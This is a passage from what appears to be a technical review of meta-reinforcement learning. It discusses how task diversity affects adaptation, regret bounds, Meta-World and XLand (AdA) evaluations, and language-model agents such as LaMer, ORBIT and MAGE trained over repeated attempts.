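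| Training data | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 frames | New mazes, after 1 frame | New mazes, after 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, walks of 10,000 frames | 25.1 | 16.4 | 24.7 |
| 32,000 mazes, walks of 100 frames | 20.5 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| 128 mazes, walks of 10,000 frames | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 128 mazes, walks of 100 frames | 21.8 | 18.0 | 19.6 |

The model trained on many mazes with long walks was the best by far on new mazes, but only after it had seen many frames. After a single frame it was the worst of the four, so a first-attempt test would have ranked the models almost in reverse. Long walks mattered as much as the number of mazes, because a model that never sees more than 100 frames of a maze in training has little chance to practise learning one. When the researchers shuffled some of the earlier frames, the model trained on 32,000 mazes lost more accuracy than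 the one trained on 128, which suggests that it relied more on the frames it was shown and less on its weights.

### Agents that choose their own data

Kirsch and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues, and Gibson and colleagues all studied pure prediction, and the world models were trained on recordings. The networks' predictions did not affect the data they received, and training provided a correct answer for every prediction. Neither is true of an agent in meta-reinforcement learning, so the thresholds may not carry over.

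Wrongly recognising a task could do more harm to an agent than to a coin predictor. The predictor still sees every toss, but an agent that mistakes a new maze for a familiar one may walk straight to where the target used to be and never enter the corridors where it would discover its mistake. Adding tasks may also require more extra training for an agent, because rewards are rarer than labels and an agent that spreads its practice over more tasks may succeed less often on each. However, an agent has to discover a good solution to a task before it can memorise one, which slows memorising and might allow learning to develop first.

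There is less evidence from agents. In a grid of 81 cells, each with its own reward, Grigsby and colleagues shuffled the cells to create new layouts and separately changed the rewards to create new objectives. An agent based on RL² got six episodes per task. Adding layouts or reward functions improved its results on new tasks, but the gap between training and test performance closed only when training included many of both. A million tasks that all share one layout may therefore be poor preparation for a second layout. This agent also learned from recordings of random play, so the experiment doesn't measure the effects of an agent choosing its own data.

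Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, trained a VariBAD agent that did collect its own data. It had to find a goal somewhere on a half-circle. With 10 training goals it failed on new ones, and with 40 it was close to optimal. Forty is far fewer than 8,192, probably because these tasks differ only in the goal's angle. With 40 goals on the half-circle, a new goal is rarely far from a training goal.

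The researchers also invented extra tasks to train on alongside the real ones. They placed a small bell curve around each training task in the agent's internal description of tasks and drew new tasks from these curves. This improved results modestly with 20 and 30 real tasks. It did not help with 10, which were too sparse, or with 40, which were already enough.

These results suggest that a task count, even one as large as AdA's 25 billion, means little unless we also know in how many ways the tasks vary.

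### What theory can guarantee

Rimon and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the number of ways in which tasks vary. Suppose d numbers describe each task, and an agent trains on n tasks. The bound applies to an agent that smooths the training tasks with bell curves, as above, and then acts optimally for the smoothed distribution. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, its expected regret on a new task is at most

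$$2\,C_{\max}\,T\,|\Theta|\,C_d\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

Here C_max is the largest cost per step, T is the number of steps in a trial, |Θ| is the size of the space of possible tasks, and C_d is a constant that depends on d. α, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the probability of tasks varies across that space. The theorem assumes that this space is bounded, that the agent has access to the numbers describing each training task, and that training and test tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that training finds the optimal policy, which it often fails to do in experiments.

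If α is 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks when d is 1 and 4,096 times as many when d is 10. If d counts every transition probability separately, a 5×5 grid with four actions and two possible costs has a d of 2,700, and the number of tasks must grow by a factor with more than 800 digits. The researchers therefore prove a second version for tasks that lie close to a lower-dimensional space, in which the exponent depends on that lower dimension.

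The bound is far too loose for planning an experiment. For a family like the half-circle, with d = 1, α = 1 and costs between 0 and C_max, the regret can never exceed C_max × T. The formula gives a smaller number than that only with more than 100 million training tasks, while the agent in the experiment needed 40. An earlier bound by Tamar and colleagues doesn't get worse in this way as d grows, but it contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the trial.

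Wang, Chen and colleagues derive error bounds for recognition and learning in world models, assuming a finite number of states and evenly spread data. The bound for recognition never falls below the mismatch between the new environment and the most similar one from training. The bound for learning shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps observed. This explains why recognition is faster but learning can eventually reach a lower error, and the cart-pole errors fitted this pattern. But in a 5×5 grid with four actions, the learning bound requires about 3.8 million steps to guarantee an error of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence), whereas trying every action once in every cell takes 100 actions plus the moves needed to get between cells.

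These results for agents assume that new tasks come from the training distribution. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allows the two distributions to differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the expected drop in return from training to test tasks is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)}+\sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right]$$

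D(P‖Q) measures the mismatch between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, and adding training tasks does not reduce it. The middle term measures how much information the meta-trained weights θ contain about the training tasks M, and it shrinks as n grows. The last term measures how much information each adapted policy φ contains about its own task. It stays above zero however many tasks there are, because adapting a policy to a task makes the policy depend on that task.

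No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the bracket is below 1. If the target is always in the northern half of the training mazes but equally often in either half of the test mazes, the mismatch term alone is 1.18. Keeping it to 0.1 would require a training distribution that leaves out no more than 0.5% of the test distribution. If an agent trains on targets in both halves and the test uses only the southern half, the term is infinite, even though the agent has practised every kind of test task. The last term can make the bound uninformative even without a mismatch. For the robot that had to run forwards or backwards, perfect adaptation reveals which of two equally likely tasks it faces, and this again adds 1.18.

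Liu avoids the infinite term with a separate bound for test tasks that are a subset of the training tasks. This bound can get worse when designers add training tasks that have little to do with the test tasks. The theory identifies factors that matter, such as the dimension of the task space and the share of relevant tasks, but a designer cannot use any of these bounds to work out how many tasks to generate.

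### Diversity and continued training

The agents discussed so far have kept their weights frozen after meta-training. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that keep training while the task distribution changes. In its grid world, called Banyan, an agent sees a goal object and has to make it by combining and transforming other objects in the right order, without being shown the recipe. The researchers can vary the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe independently.

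When the task distribution changed, agents that had trained on a wide variety of tasks started at nearly the level they had reached on the old tasks, while the success of agents trained on little variety dropped. This held for maps, objects and recipe structures, and for two training algorithms. The researchers call this systematic transfer, because the agent reuses familiar parts in new combinations.

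Over a sequence of ten distributions, however, high diversity limited agents' improvement from one distribution to the next. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures in each distribution, average success at the end of a distribution rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was 0.79 on the third and only 0.81 on the tenth. Any extra difficulty of a larger task set can't be the whole explanation, because the same high-diversity agents improved from 0.77 to 0.93 on the first distribution, which was just as varied, while training on the later ones.

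Seth and colleagues conclude that, with further training, the agents kept getting better at what all the distributions had in common but became less able to learn what was specific to each new one. They suspect that early experience fixes which features the network represents. Larger networks, a transformer memory and three established continual-learning methods all failed to restore steady improvement. One of these methods replayed earlier tasks, and another gave each distribution its own output layer. The pattern also appeared in Kinetix, a set of simulated physics puzzles. Most of these comparisons used three training runs per setting. The researchers tried the remedies only one at a time, so a combination might still work.

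## Tests on unseen tasks in simulated worlds

Most of the agents described so far were tested on tasks that differed from the training tasks in one or two details, such as a goal's position or a running speed. Simulated worlds with many kinds of task allow harder tests, because researchers can leave some kinds out of training entirely. Much of the evidence comes from two such worlds: Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, and XLand, the 3D world that DeepMind used to train AdA.

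### Meta-World

Meta-World has 50 task families for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, pushing an object, or picking it up and placing it elsewhere. Within each family, the positions of objects and goals vary. The benchmark includes three tests for meta-reinforcement learning:

- ML1 uses a single family and tests the agent on new positions.
- ML10 trains the agent on ten families and tests it on five others.
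- ML45 trains it on 45 families and tests it on the remaining five.

ML1 tests agents on new tasks from a familiar family, while ML10 and ML45 test them on new families. The usual score is the average success rate over the test tasks. With only five held-out families, each accounts for 20 percentage points of the score. An agent that always succeeds on three of them and never on the other two scores 60%, the same as an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on each.

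When Meta-World appeared in 2019, scores on the held-out families were low. It later became hard to tell how much newer methods had improved on them, because the benchmark had changed. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) traces this change to the reward functions. The first designers wrote a reward function for picking and placing an object, then modified it for the other families. In the pick-and-place task, the reward per step started slightly below zero and rose to about 1,200. At some point the developers replaced these functions with ones that stay between 0 and 10 in every family, but researchers went on comparing scores from the two versions. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributes the difference between its baseline scores and those of the original Meta-World paper to the new rewards, but adds that more tuning might have improved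 its baselines.

McLean and colleagues reran several methods with both versions of the rewards. The effect of the rewards is clearest in multi-task learning, where the agent is told which family it faces. In published results on ten families, a method called MOORE succeeded 88.7% of the time and an older one, Soft Modularization, 71.8%, but the older method's score came from the old rewards. When both methods used the new rewards, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%.

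The choice of rewards seems to have affected meta-reinforcement learning less than multi-task learning. McLean and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on held-out families among MAML with the old rewards, MAML with the new ones, and RL² with the new ones. They suggest that the multi-task methods struggled because those methods train a network to estimate future reward, which is difficult when the scale of the rewards varies so much between families. Their versions of MAML and RL² use a simple linear estimate instead.

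Studies also differ in how many episodes they give an agent to adapt before measuring its success. McLean and colleagues allowed ten, while other studies allow as few as three or as many as 25. Ranking methods by scores from different papers is therefore unreliable, even when the rewards match.

Low scores on held-out families are still common. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) trained agents only on recordings of other agents' behaviour. The best agent succeeded 83.5% of the time on the ten ML10 training families and 15% of the time on the five held-out ones. Five rival methods scored between 2.5% and 5.5% on the held-out families. With the 45 training families of ML45, success on held-out families was 24%. The researchers attribute the increase to the greater variety of training families,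 although the confidence intervals for the 15% and 24% figures overlap.

Some failures on new tasks have little to do with generalisation. In the ML1 setting, the same method succeeded on 100% of new button-pressing tasks but on under 2% of new pick-and-place tasks. It never succeeded at assembly, but the recordings it learned from contained no successful attempts at assembly either. A low score on new tasks is therefore hard to interpret without the score on the training tasks.

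### METTA's results on new families

METTA does much better, with a success rate of over 50% on the held-out families of ML10 and ML45. Najar and colleagues compared it with seven other methods, including RL², MAML, PEARL and VariBAD, giving each five training runs and the same number of environment steps. They report that METTA led by up to about 40% in success rate on held-out families, and they describe its generalisation as "substantially stronger" than that of RL². The other methods ran with the default settings from their own code, so some might do better with tuning.

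METTA has separate memories for the current episode and for earlier ones. The memory for the current episode is a small neural network f, and its weights M change after every step. METTA computes two summaries of the latest step, k and v, and trains the small network to predict v from k:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}-\eta_t\,\nabla_M\tfrac12\big\|f_M(k_t)-v_t\big\|^2$$

At the end of each episode, METTA stores a summary of it and resets the small network. In later episodes, an attention layer picks out the stored summaries relevant to the current situation. The outer loop learns the step size η, the starting weights, and how to compute the summaries.

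METTA takes gradient steps on a new task, as MAML does, but uses them to improve a prediction rather than to increase reward directly. The outer loop has to make that prediction useful, but on an unfamiliar task, a better prediction is not guaranteed to lead to more reward.

Najar and colleagues suggest that METTA does better than RL² on new families because its memory learns actively during a task. They tested the parts of their design by removing or replacing them one at a time. The table shows how each change affected performance on held-out tasks in ML10 and PointMaze, the maze task where the only reward is at the goal.

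| Change to METTA | ML10, new families | PointMaze, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory updates within an episode | Hardly any change | Large drop |
| No information from earlier episodes | Drops to about 30% | Much slower learning |
| Ordinary recurrent memory within episodes | Clearly lower | Lower |
| Current state no longer given separately to the policy | Lower | Large drop |

The top row shows that METTA generalised about equally well on ML10 with the updates switched off. This is evidence against their explanation, at least for ML10, where much of METTA's lead over RL² must come from other parts of the design, such as the stored summaries of earlier episodes.

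The updates make so little difference in ML10 because the agent can see the goal. Object and goal positions may change between episodes, but the agent observes them directly. The only hidden fact that stays the same throughout a trial is the family, and Najar and colleagues note that the agent can easily tell the families apart once it has learned them. In PointMaze the goal is hidden and at least ten steps away, so the agent must remember where it has already looked. METTA visited an average of 45% of the maze per episode, compared with 33% and 25% for two transformer-based methods, one of which visited the same cells in every episode.

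The 24 PointMaze test tasks, however, come from the same family as the 100 training tasks, and differ from them only in where the agent starts and where the goal is. METTA therefore found hidden goals in a familiar family, and succeeded on new families where it had little to find out. Neither result shows that it could find a hidden goal in a new family.

An agent also can't recognise a task family that was absent from its training. At best it can treat the new family like similar ones from training. METTA seems to do this, since its internal descriptions of test tasks were close to those of related training tasks. Nakhaei and colleagues point out that the held-out families share structure with the training families. The 50% success rate is therefore better evidence that METTA can reuse skills than that it can learn new ones.

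### XLand 2.0 and AdA's training

AdA's environment, XLand 2.0, offers far more variety than Meta-World, and more of each task is hidden from the agent. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, each task combines a world (terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and a set of rules). The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and receives a coded description of the goal, such as holding a black cube. It earns a reward at every moment the goal is met.

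The rules turn objects into other objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube may replace them both. To generate a game, the software picks a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger in order. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that use up objects the agent needs. It also hides some or all of the rules. The agent therefore has to experiment, but a wrong combination can make the task unsolvable until the next episode.

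This system can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, of which the researchers generated 25 billion in advance. Most randomly chosen tasks would teach AdA little because they are too easy or too hard. The training software therefore kept a list of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own future reward were least accurate, and trained AdA only on those. It continued to test AdA on new random tasks. If AdA's predictions were less accurate on a new task than on the best-predicted task on the list, the new task replaced that one. Only errors in the last episode of a trial counted, because large errors in earlier episodes may just mean that AdA is still exploring.

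AdA's memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 past steps, enough for at least six of the longest episodes. For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, part of AdA's training objective was to match the action probabilities of a teacher, a smaller agent that had already trained for 25 billion steps.

### AdA's results on new tasks

The researchers first tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with games and terrain not in the training set. AdA's score was its reward in the last episode of a trial divided by the best reward of a copy that they had trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well as the copy, whose reward may have been far below the maximum possible.

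AdA's score improved with more episodes on over 80% of these tasks, with the largest gain coming from the second episode. The score counts only the last episode, so the improvement isn't just the result of having more chances to succeed. On first attempts, AdA matched an agent trained only on single-episode trials, so learning to adapt did not make it worse at them. A second version of AdA, trained partly on tasks for two cooperating players, improved on almost 90% of its two-player test tasks.

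These tasks are new but come from the same source as the training tasks, so the researchers also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand to cover situations that people find intuitive. In one, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. With one or two episodes, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes reached a dead end. With more episodes, it went straight to the right objects, and with eight it did nearly as well as the copy with extra training.

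The researchers also gave these tasks to 100 people, after they had completed 23 practice tasks. Each person attempted each task in a single trial of one, two, three, five or eight episodes, because people can't erase their memory between trials. Both AdA and the people improved with more episodes, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the people's, particularly over the first few episodes. The comparison supports the claim in the paper's title, as long as "human timescale" refers only to adaptation. Before the test, the people already had a lifetime of experience with objects, and AdA had trained in XLand for 100 billion steps.

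Two further details weaken the comparison. Some people reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered their scores. More importantly, although AdA had never trained on these 30 tasks, the Adaptive Agents Team used scores on them to choose the training settings for its best agent.

AdA failed on a few tasks that people could solve. The clearest example is Spacer Tool, in which the player must bring together two objects that are destroyed if the player lifts or touches them. The solution is to push them with a third object. The researchers say that situations requiring such a tool are "extremely rare" in XLand.

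In another experiment, AdA watched an expert's demonstration in first person during the first episode, then played the remaining episodes itself. This often helped with short routes and with games that needed only one or two rules. In one task, AdA on its own tended to head for a black cube when the goal was a yellow one, apparently because of a habit from training, and a demonstration corrected this. But when a person demonstrated Spacer Tool, AdA still couldn't do it, and neither could the copy of AdA with extra training on the handwritten tasks. In the terms used earlier for exploration, AdA could not use the information even when it had it.

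After training on trials of up to six episodes, AdA continued to improve in trials of up to 13 episodes but not beyond. A smaller version trained on trials of up to 24 episodes kept improving for much longer. Extending its memory as well helped further, but a longer memory had no benefit if the training trials stayed short.

### What AdA's adaptation depends on

The Adaptive Agents Team varied the parts of AdA's training in smaller experiments. They mostly trained once per setting, which is less of a problem than usual because five runs of one version gave similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

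The type of memory had one of the largest effects. An agent with an ordinary recurrent network, as in RL², could not adapt in this world, but adding attention over stored past activity recovered most of the transformer's performance. Longer memories helped even when a shorter one could already hold the whole trial. Agents also did much worse when they trained on tasks picked at random from the pool.

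Larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps, especially in trials with more episodes and on the tasks where AdA did worst. But a large network needed a teacher. After 22 billion steps from scratch, an agent with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. When the smaller agent taught it at the start, the large one did clearly better. A teacher helped even when it was the same size as the student and the teacher's own training counted towards the total. The researchers suspect that agents form poor internal representations early in training and a teacher helps them avoid this.

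A larger task pool also improved test scores. The researchers compared a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with the full pool of 25 billion. The larger of two networks benefited more, and the researchers suggest that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool.

Neither agent can have memorised its pool, though. Each selected task took at least 30 episodes, so an agent could train on at most 11 million tasks in 25 billion steps, or about 6% of the smaller pool. It could, however, encounter the same worlds and games often. With the smaller pool, it could have practised up to about 2,800 tasks per world on average, compared with about 220 with the larger pool. The larger pool therefore probably helped because it contained more worlds and games. The experiment can't separate their effects, because both increased together.

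Another experiment replaced the varied terrain with a single empty room but kept the number of tasks about the same by using 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, performance fell once the network had more than 42 million transformer parameters, whereas with varied terrain it kept rising up to at least 75 million. The two sets of agents had different teachers, so terrain may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that the number of tasks is not very informative unless we also know how the tasks vary.

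### Between and beyond the training conditions

Neither Meta-World nor XLand provides a measure of how much held-out tasks differ from training tasks. The difference is easier to measure when tasks vary in a numerical setting, such as a robot's target speed. A test value can then fall between training values, which requires interpolation, or outside their range, which requires extrapolation.

Nakhaei and colleagues tested both with simulated robots. For each type of robot and variation, they recorded data from 20 training tasks and tested agents on 10 new tasks within the training ranges and 10 outside them. In three cases, the tasks outside the ranges filled gaps between them. For example, the cheetah robot trained on speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2, and 6 to 10, where negative speeds mean running backwards. Its out-of-range test speeds were between −6 and −2 or between 2 and 6. In the other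 six cases, the researchers intended the out-of-range tasks to lie beyond the whole training range.

The agent infers a description of the task from its experience and updates it at every step. The researchers trained the part that does this by having a network use the description to predict several steps ahead. The table shows the average return in the first episode, when the agent had no earlier attempt to learn from.

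| Robot and what varies | Outside test conditions | Return within training ranges | Return outside them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: speed | Between | 706 | 756 | +7% |
| Finger: speed | Between | 943 | 948 | +1% |
| Walker: speed | Between | 786 | 773 | −2% |
| Cheetah: speed and body length | Beyond | 935 | 866 | −7% |
| Finger: speed and link length | Beyond | 972 | 887 | −9% |
| Walker: speed and body length | Beyond | 937 | 788 | −16% |
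| Walker: friction | Beyond | 578 | 474 | −18% |
| Hopper: mass | Beyond | 566 | 583 | +3% |
| Ant: direction | Beyond | 756 | 411 | −46% |

The agents' scores fell little or not at all in conditions between those used in training, and usually fell more in conditions beyond them. Rival methods showed a similar pattern. One of them, CSRO, scored 767 on the walker's speed task both within the training ranges and in the gaps between them, but its score fell by 31% when speed and body length went beyond the training range.

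There are two exceptions. The hopper did slightly better with masses beyond the training range. The ant's large drop is probably not a case of extrapolation, because its training directions, from −π to π radians, already covered the full circle. Its test directions lay between π and 1.5π or between −1.5π and −π, and these repeat directions from the training range. For example, 1.2π is the same direction as −0.8π. All the test directions point backwards, so the ant may be worse at running that way.

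In the other rows too, a lower return outside the training range can mean that the agent generalised badly or that the task is harder for any agent, as very high speeds may be. The cheetah's higher return in the gaps suggests that the sets of test tasks differed in difficulty. Comparing each score with that of an agent trained directly on the test task would distinguish between the two explanations.

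Nakhaei and colleagues also analysed how mistakes about a task affect the agent's estimate of its future return. They showed that the error in this estimate is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P$$

Here ε^R is the error in predicting rewards, ε^P is the error in predicting what happens next, R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor. Small prediction errors can build up over many steps. With γ at 0.99, the value used in the experiments, an ε^P of 0.01 allows an error of 99 times R_max, while no return can exceed 100 times R_max.

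Each ε is the sum of three errors, which come from compressing the observations, modelling the world, and inferring which task the agent is in. In most of the experiments, the task-inference error was the largest. An agent that misidentifies an unfamiliar task can therefore do badly even if it models the robot well.

### What each test can show

The designs answer different questions, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another.

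| Test | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | Whether the agent can find hidden goals in a familiar family | Whether it could do so in another family |
| ML10 and ML45 | Whether skills carry over to new families for the same robot | Whether the agent can find hidden goals in a new family |
| 1,000 generated XLand tasks | How widely adaptation works across one generator's tasks | How the agent copes with situations the generator rarely produces |
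| 30 handwritten XLand tasks | Which kinds of situation defeat the agent | How often it would fail on a broader set of tasks |
| Robots in and out of training ranges | How performance changes as conditions move away from training | What happens when the change is not a matter of degree |

The last limitation matters most for tasks like Spacer Tool, because using one object to push another doesn't lie between or beyond other XLand tasks on any obvious scale. A possible substitute is to measure how often the training generator produces similar tasks, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did for their text puzzles. Doing this for XLand would show how rare tool use has to be before an agent fails to learn it.

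## Language models trained over several attempts at a task

AdA started with random weights, so it had to learn even that walls block the way by training in XLand. A language model pretrained on a large collection of text can already read the rules of a game, suggest a sensible move and describe what went wrong afterwards. Since December 2025, several groups have used meta-reinforcement learning to make such models better at learning from their own attempts.

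The set-up closely follows RL². At each step, the environment describes its state in words, and the model writes some reasoning followed by an action. Each action and its result go into a transcript. When an attempt ends, the environment resets, but the transcript stays in the model's context, which is the text it reads before writing. The transcript therefore serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's hidden state. Between trials, the outer loop adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the words that led to a high cross-episode return.

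A transcript can grow, unlike a hidden state, which has a fixed size. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *Connect the Dots* that a language model can use as much computation as it needs to decide what to write down for later. Context length has limited most experiments so far to a handful of attempts.

### LaMer: three attempts with written reflections

Jiang and colleagues built their system, LaMer, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. A trial consists of up to three attempts at the same puzzle and ends at the first success. After each failure, the model writes a reflection, which is a short account of its mistakes and a plan for the next attempt. By default, the context for the next attempt contains the transcript and the reflection.

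For an action at step t of attempt n, training tries to increase the return

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here g_t^(n) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of attempt n, g_0^(m) is the discounted reward of a whole later attempt m, and N is the number of attempts, numbered from zero. The cross-episode discount γ is 0.6 by default. The outer loop also trains the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

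Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with four ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms that treat every attempt as separate. For each puzzle in an update, these algorithms used 24 independent attempts, and LaMer used eight trials of up to three attempts each. Training LaMer still took about twice as long, because the attempts within a trial must run one after another.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by GiGPO, the best of the ordinary algorithms. In MineSweeper, the agent has to uncover every safe square without hitting a hidden mine. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

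| Task | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, up to three | GiGPO, one attempt | GiGPO, up to three | GiGPO with memory, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 42.4 | 55.9 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
| MineSweeper | 44.1 | 74.4 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 |
| WebShop | 67.8 | 89.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

LaMer solved the most tasks within three attempts, but on MineSweeper and WebShop it did worse than GiGPO on the first. Its objective also rewards success on later attempts. Ignoring the discount within attempts, a success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, so LaMer averages 0.60 on MineSweeper and GiGPO 0.54. A user who can give the agent only one attempt would still be better off with GiGPO on these two tasks. With a different base model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, however, Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer was ahead from the first attempt on both Sokoban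 and MineSweeper.

After failing a MineSweeper board once, LaMer solved it on the second attempt 40% of the time, compared with 6% for GiGPO. Learning from the first failure may not explain the whole gap. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary training narrows the range of things the model tries, so GiGPO's second attempt was probably often much like its first. LaMer keeps more variety, which raises the chance of success within three attempts even if the agent ignores its memory. If LaMer had an independent 44.1% chance on every attempt at every board, it would solve 82.5% within three attempts, more than it did. Real boards differ in difficulty, so independent attempts would gain less, but the increase in success over three attempts doesn't by itself prove that the agent learned from its failures.

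The experiments on memory are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of LaMer that kept only transcripts, only reflections, or both.

| Kept between attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

The agent therefore uses its memory, and on Sokoban LaMer's lead depends on the reflections. Without them, LaMer solved 34.8% of the puzzles, fewer than GiGPO's 44.1%. Adding the full transcript to the reflections made results worse, in some cases only slightly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short reflection gives more focused guidance.

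What the agent learns between attempts differs from game to game. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so a perfect planner would need only one attempt. Later attempts help because the model can avoid repeating its planning mistakes. In MineSweeper, a failed attempt reveals the location of a mine, which makes the game more like earlier maze and bandit tasks, where the agent has to discover hidden information. The best discount was about 0.6 for Sokoban and WebShop and about 0.9 for MineSweeper. The higher value gives early exploration more credit.

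Jiang and colleagues tested generalisation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained models on four types of chore and held out two. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the held-out chores that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On those that involved placing two objects, it succeeded on 50.2%, compared with 36.0%. But LaMer also led by 90.2% to 67.9% on cleaning chores, which were in training, and this lead was about as large as its lead on cooling chores. LaMer was thus better at chores generally and showed no sign of a special advantage on unfamiliar ones. The held-out types also resemble training types, since cooling an object is much like heating one. In Sokoban and MineSweeper, LaMer still led by about 10 and 5 percentage points respectively on the hardest boards, which had more boxes or mines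 than those in training.

### ORBIT: from five games to two others

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on games it was not trained on. The method, ORBIT, trains the model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack, then tests it on mazes and Mastermind. Each trial has three episodes, and the reward is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds. The model keeps the full transcript and is not asked to write reflections.

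The table shows success rates in the third episode for Qwen3-8B before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning on single episodes of the same five games, and after ORBIT.

| Held-out game | Before training | Ordinary training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

In the mazes, ordinary training produced most of the improvement and most of the increase in exploration. After a failed first episode, the untrained model visited an average of 1.6 new positions in the second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 after ORBIT. Training on several attempts made a much bigger difference in Mastermind, where ordinary training lowered success by 0.06 and ORBIT raised it by 0.32.

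ORBIT's 59% success rate in this Mastermind game shows that it used information from earlier episodes. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities, and the player gets three guesses per episode. The reply to each guess gives the number of digits in the right place and the number in the wrong place. Working through the possible replies shows that no strategy can solve more than 57 of the 120 codes within three guesses, so a player with no memory of earlier episodes can't succeed more than 47.5% of the time on randomly chosen codes. The untrained model and the ordinary one scored well below that limit. ORBIT is still far from perfect play, since it has usually seen the replies to six guesses by the third episode.

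Lin and colleagues trained for only 100 updates, with a batch size of 64 and four trials for each version of a game. In one place they say the batch is 64 trajectories, where a trajectory is a whole trial, but their wording elsewhere could also mean 64 game versions. Training therefore used either 6,400 trials (19,200 episodes) or 25,600 trials (76,800 episodes). With 512 versions of each training game, or 2,560 in all, each version was sampled about 0.6 times on average under the first reading and 2.5 times under the second.

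ORBIT also worked better with larger models. Going from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters helped most in the third episode and least in the first, where the largest model sometimes did worse. Averaged over the two held-out games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. This comparison somewhat favours ORBIT, because in the model-size experiments Lin and colleagues picked the saved version of each model that did best on the test games.

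### Learning about opponents and hidden rules

In MAGE (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the hidden part of the task is the opponent's strategy, which the model has to work out. In each trial, the model plays several games in a row of tic-tac-toe or Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, against one opponent with a fixed strategy. The opponent changes from trial to trial.

MAGE rewards improvement. Each episode earns its own result minus that of the previous episode, so over three episodes with results R₁, R₂ and R₃ the total is

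$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$$

MAGE applies a cross-episode discount of 0.6, so the terms don't cancel exactly and the first episode keeps a weight of 0.4. Without the discount, only the last episode would count, and the model would be free to experiment in the first two.

MAGE succeeded 67.2% of the time against a search program at tic-tac-toe, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for GiGPO. The poker results are weak evidence about adaptation, because MAGE and GiGPO both reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6% and plain prompting with no training reached 64.8%. Training on a mix of opponents worked well only if each comparison group contained a single opponent. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponents within a group, tic-tac-toe success fell to 54.7%, probably because a win against a weak opponent then looked like good play.

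When Yang and colleagues reran LaMer, it performed much worse than in the original study by Jiang and colleagues. It scored lower than GiGPO on Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%), whereas in the original study it scored well above GiGPO on both. The two teams used the same base model and discount, but Yang and colleagues let the model reason at greater length before acting. LaMer's advantage may therefore depend on details of the set-up that have little to do with training over several attempts.

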